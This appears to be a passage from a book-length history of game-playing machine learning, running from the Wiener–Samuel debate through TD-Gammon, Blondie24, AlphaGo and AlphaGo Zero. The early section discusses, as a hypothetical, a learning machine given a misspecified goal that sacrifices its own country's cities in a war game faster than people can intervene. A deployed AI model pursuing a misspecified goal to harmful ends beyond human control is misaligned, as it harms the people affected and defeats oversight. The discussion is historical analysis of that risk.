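Samuel's reply was most effective on this point. He was defending the opinion that Wiener had set out to refute. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that, except when it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, quotes the same sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" in the middle.

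Samuel also argued that any intention a machine seems to have is either one the programmer specified in advance or a "subsidiary" one the machine derived from it by following the programmer's rules. For example, he specified that his checkers program should try to win. Its search might then favor trading a pair of men, although he had never told it to make that trade. Samuel thought that anyone who believed machines had any other intentions must believe either in magic or that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

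Samuel extended the argument in an interview with *Fortune* magazine. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports Samuel's view that programs would one day modify their own rules and that machines would design more powerful machines. But people would first have to show them how, and because this would require still greater human understanding, people would stay ahead of the machines. Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

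The argument is weakest where it moves from instructing a machine to understanding what it will do. A person can specify how a machine should learn without knowing what it will learn. Samuel wrote the rule by which his program adjusted its weights and understood it well, but he still had to run the program to find out what the weights would be.

Samuel also told *Fortune* that the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, and that in a few seconds it could make an analysis that would take a person years. He meant that the machine was not superior to people in any deeper way, but his comparison supports Wiener's point about time, because nobody could fully check such an analysis before the machine acted. Burck mentions a similar warning from David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who feared that military computers would react too fast for the people nominally in charge. Burck objected that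 they were arguing from supposition rather than experience, which in 1964 was a fair criticism of Wiener too.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

Samuel's claim is much older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Halpern still defends this view in *No Ghost in the Machine*. He takes Lovelace to mean that a computer can do anything we know how to instruct it to do, but nothing else. He thinks the first part explains why computers keep performing feats that look like thinking.

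The British mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 essay "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He wrote that machines often surprised him because he had not fully worked out what they would do, and argued that knowing a fact does not mean knowing everything that follows from it. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their original work had not simply grown from what others had taught them.

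Halpern replies that surprise is a poor test because it depends on what the observer expects. An audience is surprised when a magician makes an elephant vanish, but it would be more surprised if the trick failed and the elephant were still there. He is right about surprise, but Turing's point about consequences still holds. The rules of checkers determine which side, if either, can force a win, yet nobody in 1960 knew the answer. If programming the rules counts as "putting in" the answer, then writing down the axioms of geometry counts as putting in all the theorems. The objection is then impossible to refute, but it no longer bears on whether the programmer can foresee what the machine will do.

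Turing also distinguished between giving a machine the ability to learn and giving it the results of learning. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes his remark that a teacher could arrange a machine's experiences to build up a structure decided in advance. Turing called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. Samuel largely avoided it by having his program find the weights through self-play.

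### Three senses of exceeding a programmer

A machine might exceed its programmer by playing better, by finding strategies the programmer did not know, or by having goals the programmer did not give it. Wiener and Samuel did not distinguish between these, and for the checkers program the answer is different for each.

Samuel conceded in 1959 that a program could play better than its author. Later accounts differ on how long his program stayed ahead of him. Wiener wrote that it beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable time, until Samuel studied the game a little more and began to win again. In 1964 Burck wrote that the program was beating Samuel consistently. Wiener argued that Samuel would have had no difficulty winning if he had foreseen all the program's new habits. This doesn't quite follow, because a player can know an opponent's habits and still lose to deeper calculation.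 So better play alone doesn't show that the program had found anything its programmer didn't know.

The 1959 paper contains more direct evidence of that. Samuel stated at the outset that he had not specified the correct signs and weights of the terms because he did not know them. After 13 or 14 games of the second series, many of the initial signs turned out to be wrong. The program learned from play which features helped and which did harm. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

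The program had found weights that Samuel did not know, but this is much less than finding a strategy new to checkers masters. Samuel could therefore tell *Fortune*, without contradicting himself, that the program used no techniques unknown to man.

Samuel was right about his program's goals, since nothing in his results suggests that it had any of its own. He described the fixed sign of the piece-advantage term as one of the instructions "defining its task". The program could give more weight to mobility or to control of the center, but only because these correlated with better scores later.

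Neither Wiener's war game nor give-away checkers requires a machine with intentions of its own. If a programmer reverses the sign of the piece-advantage term by mistake, the program tries to lose its pieces, which is the intention he specified but not the one he had. In the war game, the decision to sacrifice one's own cities is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, since the machine derives it from the programmer's goal by the programmer's rules. The country would therefore be destroyed even if everything Samuel said about machines were true.

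### What Wiener proposed, and Samuel's last word

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener granted that, in one sense, a machine's designer builds in all of its unexpected intelligence. By then he was more concerned with how people define success. In checkers, the winner is never in doubt. Without a clear criterion, he wrote, a game is like the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and no player can learn a successful policy. Many useful activities fall between these extremes. Wiener's example was translation, which people can judge but cannot reduce to formal rules. He suggested that an expert translator act as critic and teach the machine through exercises.

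He also wanted people to be able to intervene while a machine was running. He said he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He had less faith in devices designed to fail harmlessly, because an engineer can make a pump empty itself instead of exploding only if the engineer already knows that pumps explode.

Samuel returned to the dispute in 1981, when the mathematician P. R. Masani sent him a paper that Wiener had written in 1952. In comments that share the paper's title, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Samuel praised it as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see his fears prove largely unjustified. In another draft, Samuel (1981) complained that people who followed Wiener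 were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

But Wiener had blamed man's failings too. In the 1952 paper he wrote that the danger lay in machines that embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not in any independent will. Samuel, in one of his drafts, called this conclusion still valid. A badly scored war game is one such shortcoming, so the two men were closer than their exchange in *Science* suggests. Their real disagreement was about how much worse a fast machine that learns could make a human mistake. Samuel could point out that two decades had passed without the disaster Wiener feared. That is some evidence against alarm, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone trained a machine on the wrong goal and could not stop it in time.

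Samuel also recognized that Wiener was calm in 1952 partly because he believed computers would remain far simpler than the brain. By 1981 engineers expected to fit a million circuit elements on a chip one centimeter square. Samuel wrote that Wiener would have been much more obsessed with the dangers if he had foreseen this.

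## TD-Gammon and Blondie24: learning the features Samuel had to supply

Samuel's checkers program learned how much each feature of the board mattered, but people had to define the features first. Around 1990 Gerald Tesauro, another IBM researcher, trained backgammon networks that started from little more than the positions of the pieces. He trained some by self-play and others with the same design on an expert's moves, so his results allow a direct comparison of the two methods.

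In backgammon, each player has 15 pieces on a track of 24 spaces called points. The players roll dice and move in opposite directions, and the first to take all their pieces off the board wins. A player can hit a lone enemy piece by landing on it, which sends it back to the start, but can't land on a point that holds two or more enemy pieces. A player who wins before the opponent has taken any pieces off scores a *gammon*, worth double.

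### The same network with two kinds of training

Tesauro's first success was Neurogammon, a neural network that he trained on recorded expert games and gave hand-made features for ideas that experts use. It won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad with five wins and no losses. According to Tesauro's *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (1989), it was the first learning program to win a tournament.

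Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, then left out the hand-made features and compared two ways of training the same network. The network had 198 inputs, most of which recorded how many pieces of each color stood on each point. The inputs fed into as many as 40 *hidden units*. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds up the results, and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1. The network combines these numbers into an estimate of who will win. Each hidden unit is in effect a feature, and training determines what it measures.

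The inputs still reflected a little human knowledge. *Applications and Case Studies*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, points out that the inputs marked lone pieces, which the opponent can hit, separately from pairs, which block a point.

One set of networks learned from more than 15,000 positions in which an expert had chosen the best move. Training raised the score of that move above the scores of the other legal moves, an approach Tesauro had developed in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988). The other networks learned only by playing against themselves, and the largest of them played 200,000 games.

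The best self-taught network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, which played about as well as typical commercial programs. The best expert-trained network won 59.4%. Tesauro estimated that a decent intermediate player would win about 60% of games against Gammontool and an expert about 75%. When the two networks played each other 10,000 times, the self-taught one won 55%. It also tied with Neurogammon over 10,000 games, without any of Neurogammon's hand-made features.

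The expert-trained networks nevertheless matched the expert's choice more often in 500 test positions. AlphaGo Zero showed the same pattern 25 years later.

Self-play produced several hundred times as many positions as the expert had marked, since 200,000 games of 50 to 60 moves contain at least 10 million. The experiment therefore shows the practical advantage of a method that can keep producing positions, but not that a position from self-play teaches more than an expert's example. The programs trained to imitate the expert also learned from him alone, so other experts' examples couldn't offset his errors.

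Tesauro also noticed a difference in style. The expert-trained networks played a patient blocking game, as their teacher did, which often led to complicated positions that they judged badly. The self-taught networks preferred to run and attack. They had learned to handle the positions their own style produced, which a network trained to copy an expert would not necessarily learn to do.

### How temporal-difference learning works

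The self-taught networks learned with TD(λ), a method Richard Sutton had published in 1988. For every legal move, the network estimates White's chance of winning from the position that would result. The program makes the move with the highest estimate when White is to play and the lowest when Black is to play. After each move, it adjusts the network so that earlier estimates come closer to the newest one.

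Let vₜ be the estimate at step t, and let gₜ be the amount by which vₜ would rise per unit increase in a particular weight. The change in that weight is

α × (vₜ₊₁ − vₜ) × (gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …).

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the correction. The trace parameter, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. At 0, the program corrects only the latest estimate, while at 1 it corrects every estimate since the start of the game at full strength.

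Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7. Suppose the first three estimates in a game are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65, and that g is 0.2 for the first position and 0.3 for the second. When the third estimate arrives, the difference is 0.10, and the weight changes by

0.1 × 0.10 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.0044.

The change would be 0.003 with λ at 0 and 0.005 with λ at 1. The program adjusts each of several thousand weights this way after every move.

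At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate. It is 1 if White won and 0 if Black won. (Networks that also predicted gammons had four such outputs.) If the last estimate was 0.9 and White wins, the difference is 0.1. If Black wins, it is −0.9. The correction reaches the final positions first, and over many games it works its way back to earlier ones. With λ at 1, the differences that affect the first estimate add up to

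(v₂ − v₁) + (v₃ − v₂) + … + (result − last estimate) = result − v₁,

so the method amounts to training every position on the result of its game.

Samuel's delta was not tied to the final result of the game, so he needed the fixed piece-advantage term. Tesauro could do without an intermediate goal of that kind because a backgammon network that always output 0.5 would be wrong by 0.5 at the end of every game.

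But the results come from the network's own games, so if neither side can exploit a certain mistake, that mistake will look harmless. Tesauro warned that a program could settle into play that was self-consistent but poor.

He also examined the weights of the best self-taught network and found hidden units that a backgammon player would recognize as useful features. One measured Black's lead in the race, and another responded to conditions that favor a Black attack, such as lone White pieces and strong Black points near home. Samuel had found no satisfactory way to make a program generate its own features.

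Tesauro could also run far more games than Samuel, whose first series had 28. Tesauro estimated that each game's result supplies about one bit of information, or two counting gammons, and that several thousand weights need 4 to 8 bits each, which suggests that training needs tens of thousands of games.

### The versions and their results

The network that tied with Neurogammon is now usually called TD-Gammon 0.0. For version 1.0, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the raw board and kept the self-play training. Later versions also searched ahead when choosing moves, but not as part of learning. The figures below come from *Applications and Case Studies*, except the 200,000 games for the first version, which is Tesauro's figure.

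| Version | Self-play games | Input | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 200,000 or 300,000 | Raw board | 1 ply | Level with Neurogammon |
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Features added | 1 ply | Lost 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Features added | 2 ply | Lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Features added | 2 ply | Lost 1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Features added | 3 ply | Won 6 points in 20 games |

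Versions 1.0 to 3.0 played against some of the world's best players. Version 1.0 lost about a quarter of a point per game to three of them, including the former world champions Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel. Tesauro (1995) wrote in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that most commercial programs would have lost well over one point per game at that level. According to IBM, version 2.0 won 19 of its 38 games at a World Cup event in 1992, but it lost on points because some games counted for more. Version 2.1 led Robertie throughout a session until he won the last game.

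These samples are small for a game with dice. The versions also differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from extra self-play and how much from search. The hand-made features clearly mattered. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro wrote that the program reached a strong intermediate level with only the raw board as input, and played very close to the level of the best people with the features added. The program that rivaled champions had therefore learned to evaluate positions by itself, but it still relied on some human concepts.

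In *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), Tesauro concluded that TD-Gammon with a shallow search surpassed the best human players. He found that it was much better than they were at moving the pieces but only slightly better at deciding when to double the stakes. Version 3.1 lost an exhibition match to Malcolm Davis by 8 points in 1998. The encyclopedia article *TD Gammon* attributes the defeat mainly to one mistaken double that lost the program 32 points.

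### The openings that experts changed

For about 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to move a piece from their 6 point to their 5 point. This move, called *slotting*, risks a hit in return for a chance to build a strong blocking point quickly. TD-Gammon gave a higher rating to *splitting*, which uses the 1 to separate the two pieces farthest from home.

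Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992. It used *rollouts*, in which a computer plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. A few leading players tried the split and did well in tournaments. By 1995 almost everyone played it, and slotting had nearly disappeared. The tournament results are important evidence because TD-Gammon played both sides in its own rollouts, so its errors in judging positions could also have skewed the rollout results.

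The program also disagreed with experts in harder positions. In the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon would have played two of the four 4s differently, and in its rollouts this play was better by nearly a tenth of a point. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, considered the program's judgment far better than his own in complicated positions, but he thought people were better in simple technical ones, where they could calculate the answer.

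TD-Gammon went further than Samuel's program by finding moves that the best players had rejected or overlooked. A program trained to match those players' openings would have learned to slot.

### Why backgammon suited the method

Tesauro had not expected training on the whole game to work. An untrained network wins about 1% of games against Gammontool, and its games against itself can last thousands of moves. But they end, because pieces move backward only when the opponent hits them. In many other games, random play could repeat positions forever and never produce a result to learn from.

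The dice also force the program into positions it would not have chosen. Without them, a program in self-play may keep repeating a narrow set of games and never reach the positions where its strategy fails. They make the values smoother too, since a small change in the position usually changes the chance of winning only a little, whereas in chess, under perfect play, a small change can turn a win into a loss.

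Simple ideas work fairly well in backgammon too. In its first few thousand games, the network learned that lone pieces are bad and blocked points are good. A weighted sum of the inputs can express these ideas and is enough to play better than a typical human beginner. The network then learned exceptions, such as that the 7 point is valuable early on but becomes a liability once the other pieces are home.

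Finally, a program can choose good moves even when its estimates are inaccurate. Tesauro gave an example in which two moves win 84.6% and 84.0% of the time. A network that estimates 84.2% and 84.3% is nearly right about both but picks the worse move, while one that estimates 71.9% and 62.1% is badly wrong but picks the better move. TD-Gammon's errors were often large, but they were similar for the similar positions it compared, so they largely canceled out.

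### How much credit belongs to the dice

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that the game and the self-play setup explained most of TD-Gammon's success. To test this, they used a far cruder method, hill-climbing. They started with a network of 3,980 weights, all zero, and made a challenger by adding random noise to them. If the challenger won at least three of four games, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way toward the challenger's. They later required more wins so that a challenger was less likely to succeed by luck.

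After 100,000 rounds, Pollack and Blair's champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best player won about 45%. They believed this was close to the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks, which would mean that temporal-difference learning had not been essential.

Pollack and Blair suggested that even this method worked because, as long as the two sides in backgammon can still hit each other, the chance of winning usually stays between about 15% and 85%, so almost every move can affect the result. In Monopoly, by contrast, an early lead tends to grow. They also worried that two copies might in effect collude by steering for draws or familiar positions, where neither exposes the other's weaknesses, and called such outcomes "mediocre stable states". Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep disrupting familiar patterns.

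They also trained networks against fixed opponents of three different strengths. These networks all did worse than one trained by the same procedure against itself, probably because self-play kept the games close to even.

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied by testing his old networks against Pubeval. The network with 20 hidden units, the same number as Pollack and Blair's, won 55.7% of its games, and the one with 40 won 60.2%. He estimated the gap between the 20-unit network and theirs at 400 to 550 rating points, at least as large as the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

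Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a weighted sum of the inputs. It could not even equal Pubeval, which itself uses weighted sums. When he repeated the experiment, his network reached 41% against Pubeval, and its weights were still so small that the hidden units had almost no squashing effect.

The reply refutes the claim that the two methods reached similar levels. Pollack and Blair's explanation still helps account for how self-play could start from nothing, and in 1995 Tesauro himself had named the dice as a key ingredient. Temporal-difference learning seems to have mattered most for getting beyond the simple ideas.

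Chess and Go lacked several of these advantages. Researchers had begun to apply the method to both by 1995, and Tesauro called the early results encouraging, but none approached TD-Gammon's. He expected a weighted sum of the raw board to be much less useful in these games, because a piece's value depends heavily on the pieces around it. A program that started with such a sum might play worse than a human beginner. Programs would also need an artificial source of variety, such as random starting positions or randomly chosen moves. One forced sequence can also overturn an evaluation made without looking ahead, and later programs dealt with this by searching during training as well as play.

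### Blondie24

Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel returned to Samuel's game, which has no dice, and used a method closer to Pollack and Blair's. They wanted to know whether a program could learn from its overall results alone, without assigning credit to particular moves. Chellapilla and Fogel (1999) reported in *Co-evolving checkers-playing programs using only win, lose, or draw* that an early network reached a rating of 1750 after 100 games against people. A longer run produced the player they described in *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*. That player is better known as Blondie24, the name Skycak (2022) uses in *Reimplementing Blondie24*.

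Blondie24's network received the contents of the 32 playable squares and the difference in pieces between the two sides. Its first layer covered overlapping square blocks of the board, from 3×3 up to the full 8×8, so it had information about which squares were near each other. Chellapilla and Fogel also supplied a minimax search, normally four ply deep in training. They did not supply features such as mobility or control of the center, and they let evolution set the value of a king.

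They started with 15 random networks. In each generation, every network produced one offspring with randomly altered weights, which made 30 players. Each player started five games against randomly chosen opponents and also played in games that others started. A win scored 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −2. The 15 players with the highest totals survived to the next generation. At 150 games per generation, the 840 generations came to 126,000 games and took six months.

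Chellapilla and Fogel overstated the case when they compared this to learning a game without being told its object, because the search gave winning positions the highest possible score and losing positions the lowest. The piece difference was also a substantial hint, since Samuel had relied on it too.

The best network then played 165 games on a public website against people who did not know their opponent was a program. It usually searched eight ply. Its rating averaged about 2046, which put it in the expert class, just below master, and above 99.61% of the site's players. Against players rated 2100 or more, it won 3 games, drew 5 and lost 17.

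To test whether the network had learned more than how to count pieces, Chellapilla and Fogel matched it against a program that evaluated positions only by counting pieces. When both searched eight ply, the network won 10 games, lost 1 and drew 3, although another program had to play out most of the games to settle the results. When both had equal computing time, the piece-counter could search deeper, and the network won 8, lost 2 and drew 4. The second match was too short to rule out luck, but the first is good evidence that the network had learned something useful about position, though Chellapilla and Fogel could not identify what.

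Blondie24 showed that self-play could work without dice, at least with the help of a population of players, a search and a piece count. Chinook, the strongest checkers program of the time, relied on features that people had chosen and weighted by hand, a library of grandmaster games, deep search and a table of perfect play for positions with up to eight pieces. In 2007, its developers proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

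## How AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero learn

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. A player captures enemy stones by filling every empty point next to them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Programs for checkers and chess had surpassed human players by searching ahead and judging positions with a value function, but people generally believed Go was too complex for this. The AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks to judge Go positions. Its 2016 program, AlphaGo, began by learning from human games. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches instead.

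### AlphaGo in 2016

AlphaGo's training had three stages, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. In the first, imitation learning, they trained a *policy network*, which gives each legal move a probability, on 30 million positions from the online server KGS. It predicted the human move in 57% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other groups. They also trained a much simpler policy that predicted the human move only 24.2% of the time but chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the network took 3 milliseconds.

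In the second stage, self-play, a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves it had played more probable if it won and less probable if it lost. The refined network beat the original in more than 80% of games when neither used search.

In the third stage, the researchers trained a *value network* to predict who would win from a given position. When they trained it on complete human games, it memorized the results, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the refined network play 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network on one position from each. Its error was now 0.226 on positions it had seen and 0.234 on new ones, so it was memorizing very little.

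During a game, AlphaGo combined these parts in a *Monte Carlo tree search*. This method explores possible continuations one at a time, in runs called simulations, and returns more often to the moves that look best. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo judged it in two ways. The value network gave an estimate v, and a rollout, played to the end by the fast policy, gave a result z of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The search used the mixture

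(1 − λ)v + λz.

When λ is 0.5, an estimate of 0.2 and a won rollout, which counts as 1, average to 0.6. The version with this equal weighting won at least 95% of its games against versions that used other combinations of the parts.

The search also needed a policy network to suggest which moves to examine. The refined network was the stronger player, but AlphaGo played better when the human-trained network guided the search. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins and losses concentrates on the single best one. This is plausible, since a search that hardly looks at the alternatives can't correct the network's error when its top-ranked move is wrong. However, the value network, which judged positions, worked better when it learned from the refined network's games than from the human-trained network's games.

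Self-play had therefore improved AlphaGo's evaluation of positions but produced a policy that was worse at guiding the search. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem by training its policy to match the share of simulations that the search gives each move, so the policy keeps some probability on every move that the search simulated often.

### One network with two outputs

AlphaGo Zero has a single network in place of separate policy and value networks:

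(p, v) = f_θ(s).

Here s is the position and θ is the set of network weights, which start out random. The input consists of 17 grids of zeros and ones. Eight show the stones of the player to move, now and on the previous seven turns, eight show the same for the opponent, and the last shows whether Black or White is to move. The network needs the history because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

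The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output v estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a value of 0.3 corresponds to a 65% chance of winning. A position worth v to one player is worth −v to the other.

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues compared the single network with separate networks for predicting moves and evaluating positions, all trained on the same games. The single network predicted moves slightly less accurately but raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points. They attribute this partly to saved computing time, but more to the network having to learn one internal description of the board that serves both tasks.

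### How the search chooses moves

For every move a from a position s in its search tree, AlphaGo Zero stores three numbers. P(s, a) is the *prior*, the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N(s, a) counts how many simulations have gone through the move, and Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions they reached. At each step of a simulation, the program takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

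U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The sum runs over all moves b from the position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. Q favors moves that have turned out well so far. U is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has seldom tried. Each visit to a move adds 1 to the denominator, while the numerator grows only with the square root of the total number of visits. The bonus for a much-visited move therefore shrinks, and its Q counts for more.

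When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it. The program stores p as the priors for the moves from that position and carries v back along the path, reversing its sign at each change of player. It adds one to the visit count of each move on the path and updates that move's Q to the new average. AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts, so the network's value is its only estimate for a position where the game is not over.

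AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then turned the visit counts into *search probabilities*:

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ).

At a temperature τ of 1, the search probabilities are each move's share of the visits. Visit counts are more reliable than Q, because a move can have a high Q after one lucky evaluation, but it gets many visits only if its Q stays high.

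### A small search, step by step

Suppose a position has only two moves, A and B. The network gives A a prior of 0.7 and B a prior of 0.3. Every simulation through A returns −0.1 and every simulation through B returns +0.3, both from the point of view of the player to move. The constant c is 1, and an unvisited move has a Q of 0.

The total under the square root also includes one visit for the position itself, as in the version of the formula in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022). Without that visit, the square root would be 0 at the start and the priors would not affect the first choice.

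In the first simulation, A scores 0 + 0.7 × 1/1 = 0.7 and B scores 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.3, so the search visits A. In the second simulation, A has one visit and the total is 2. A now scores −0.1 + 0.7 × √2/2 = 0.395 and B scores 0 + 0.3 × √2/1 = 0.424, so the search visits B. The remaining steps work the same way.

| Simulation | Total under the root | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Visits to A and B |
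|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.395 | 0.424 | B | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.506 | 0.560 | B | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.600 | 0.500 | A | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.422 | 0.524 | B | 2, 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.472 | 0.484 | B | 2, 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.517 | 0.459 | A | 3, 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.395 | 0.470 | B | 3, 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.425 | 0.450 | B | 3, 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.453 | 0.436 | A | 4, 6 |

After ten simulations, A has 4 visits and B has 6. At a temperature of 1, the search probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and these become the network's training target. The network had given A more than twice the probability of B, but ten simulations reversed that order. With 100 simulations, about 85 would go to B.

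The program's designer chooses what value the search gives a move it has not yet visited. A value of 0 makes unvisited moves look good to a player who is losing everywhere else and bad to one who is winning. KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), instead uses the value of the current position minus an amount that grows as the search covers more of the likely moves.

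### From a finished game to a training example

In a self-play game, the same network and search choose the moves for both sides. The program stores each position with its search probabilities π. The game ends when both players pass, one side resigns or 722 moves have been played. The program then scores the board by a fixed set of rules and labels every stored position with z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost.

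The program varies its self-play games in two ways. For the first 30 moves, it picks moves in proportion to how often the search visited them, and after that it always plays the most visited one. At the start of each search, it also replaces a quarter of the network's prior with random noise, so that even moves the network rates as unlikely have some chance of a visit. Resigning saves time, but the program might resign games it could still win, and those mistakes could go unnoticed. DeepMind made it play 10% of games to the end and used them to keep wrong resignations below 5%.

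Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of error:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is the sum of π(a) × log p(a) over all moves, with the sign reversed. It is smallest when p equals π. In the two-move example, the network's old probabilities give −(0.4 × log 0.7 + 0.6 × log 0.3) = 0.865. If the network had given 0.4 and 0.6, the term would be 0.673, the lowest value possible for this target. The last term discourages large weights, which helps prevent memorizing. Its c is a separate constant, which DeepMind set to 0.0001.

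*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, points out that the policy's target is available as soon as each search ends. The value's target is available only when the game ends. A game of 200 moves therefore provides 200 policy targets but only one result. Tesauro's backgammon networks learned only from such results and from their own later estimates.

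### Why this climbs

Silver and colleagues describe the method as a form of *policy iteration*, a classic procedure that alternates between improving a policy and estimating how well the improved policy does.

The search improves on the network's priors. In the two-move example, a player who followed the priors would get an average value of 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.02, while one who followed the search probabilities would get 0.4 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.14. Training then builds this improvement into the network, so the next search starts from it. Suppose the network learns 0.4 and 0.6 exactly and its values stay the same. Ten more simulations then give A 2 visits and B 8. If the network learns those proportions too, another ten give A 1 visit and B 9. In a real game, better priors at every later position also let the search run more of its simulations on sensible continuations.

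This depends on the values being roughly right, and game results correct them. Suppose the player who chooses B wins only 20% of the time. The average result is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The squared error is smallest when the estimate equals the average result, so training lowers B's value from +0.3 toward −0.6, and later searches favor A again.

With λ set to 1, Tesauro's method also trains the estimate for every position on the final result, but TD-Gammon did not search ahead during training. AlphaGo Zero trains on the results of games in which both sides search, so its network learns to predict how a player much stronger than the network alone would fare from each position.

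### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), at University College London, worked out the same idea independently and named it *expert iteration* in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The "expert" is a tree search, and the "apprentice" is a network that learns to copy it. The apprentice guides the search, which makes the expert stronger, and the process repeats. They published after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it came out, and they added value networks later.

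Other researchers had already taught a network to copy tree search in Atari games, but the search never used the network, so the search could not improve. The version of expert iteration that keeps all its earlier examples would be the same as DAgger, the remedy for compounding errors, if its expert did not improve.

Anthony and colleagues separately measured several steps that AlphaGo Zero combines. They used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on a 9 × 9 grid. After training on a plain tree search, the network alone won 87 of 162 games against that search. A search guided by the network beat the plain search in 97% of games, whereas a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Later in training, networks playing without search comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds.

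"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" compares two training targets for networks that play Hex. One network learned only which move the search finally chose, and the other learned each move's share of the search's visits. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equally good, their visit shares are close, so the network is penalized only slightly for confusing them. It can therefore become more accurate in positions where the choice matters.

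Finally, they compared expert iteration with the kind of self-play that had refined AlphaGo's policy network in 2016. Expert iteration learned faster, reached a higher level and showed no sign of instability. Because the search considers several replies to every move, they thought it kept the network from fitting itself to its current opponent. This may be why cycling through strategies, a known danger of self-play, did not disrupt their training. The search could still miss a reply that causes trouble.

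### When the climb stalls

Anthony and colleagues found that the speed of learning depends on how much stronger the search is than the network, which limits what the network can gain in a round, and on how closely the network copies the search. Learning stops if the search is no stronger than the network or if the network can't copy it. No search can improve on perfect play, but the search can also stop helping long before play is perfect.

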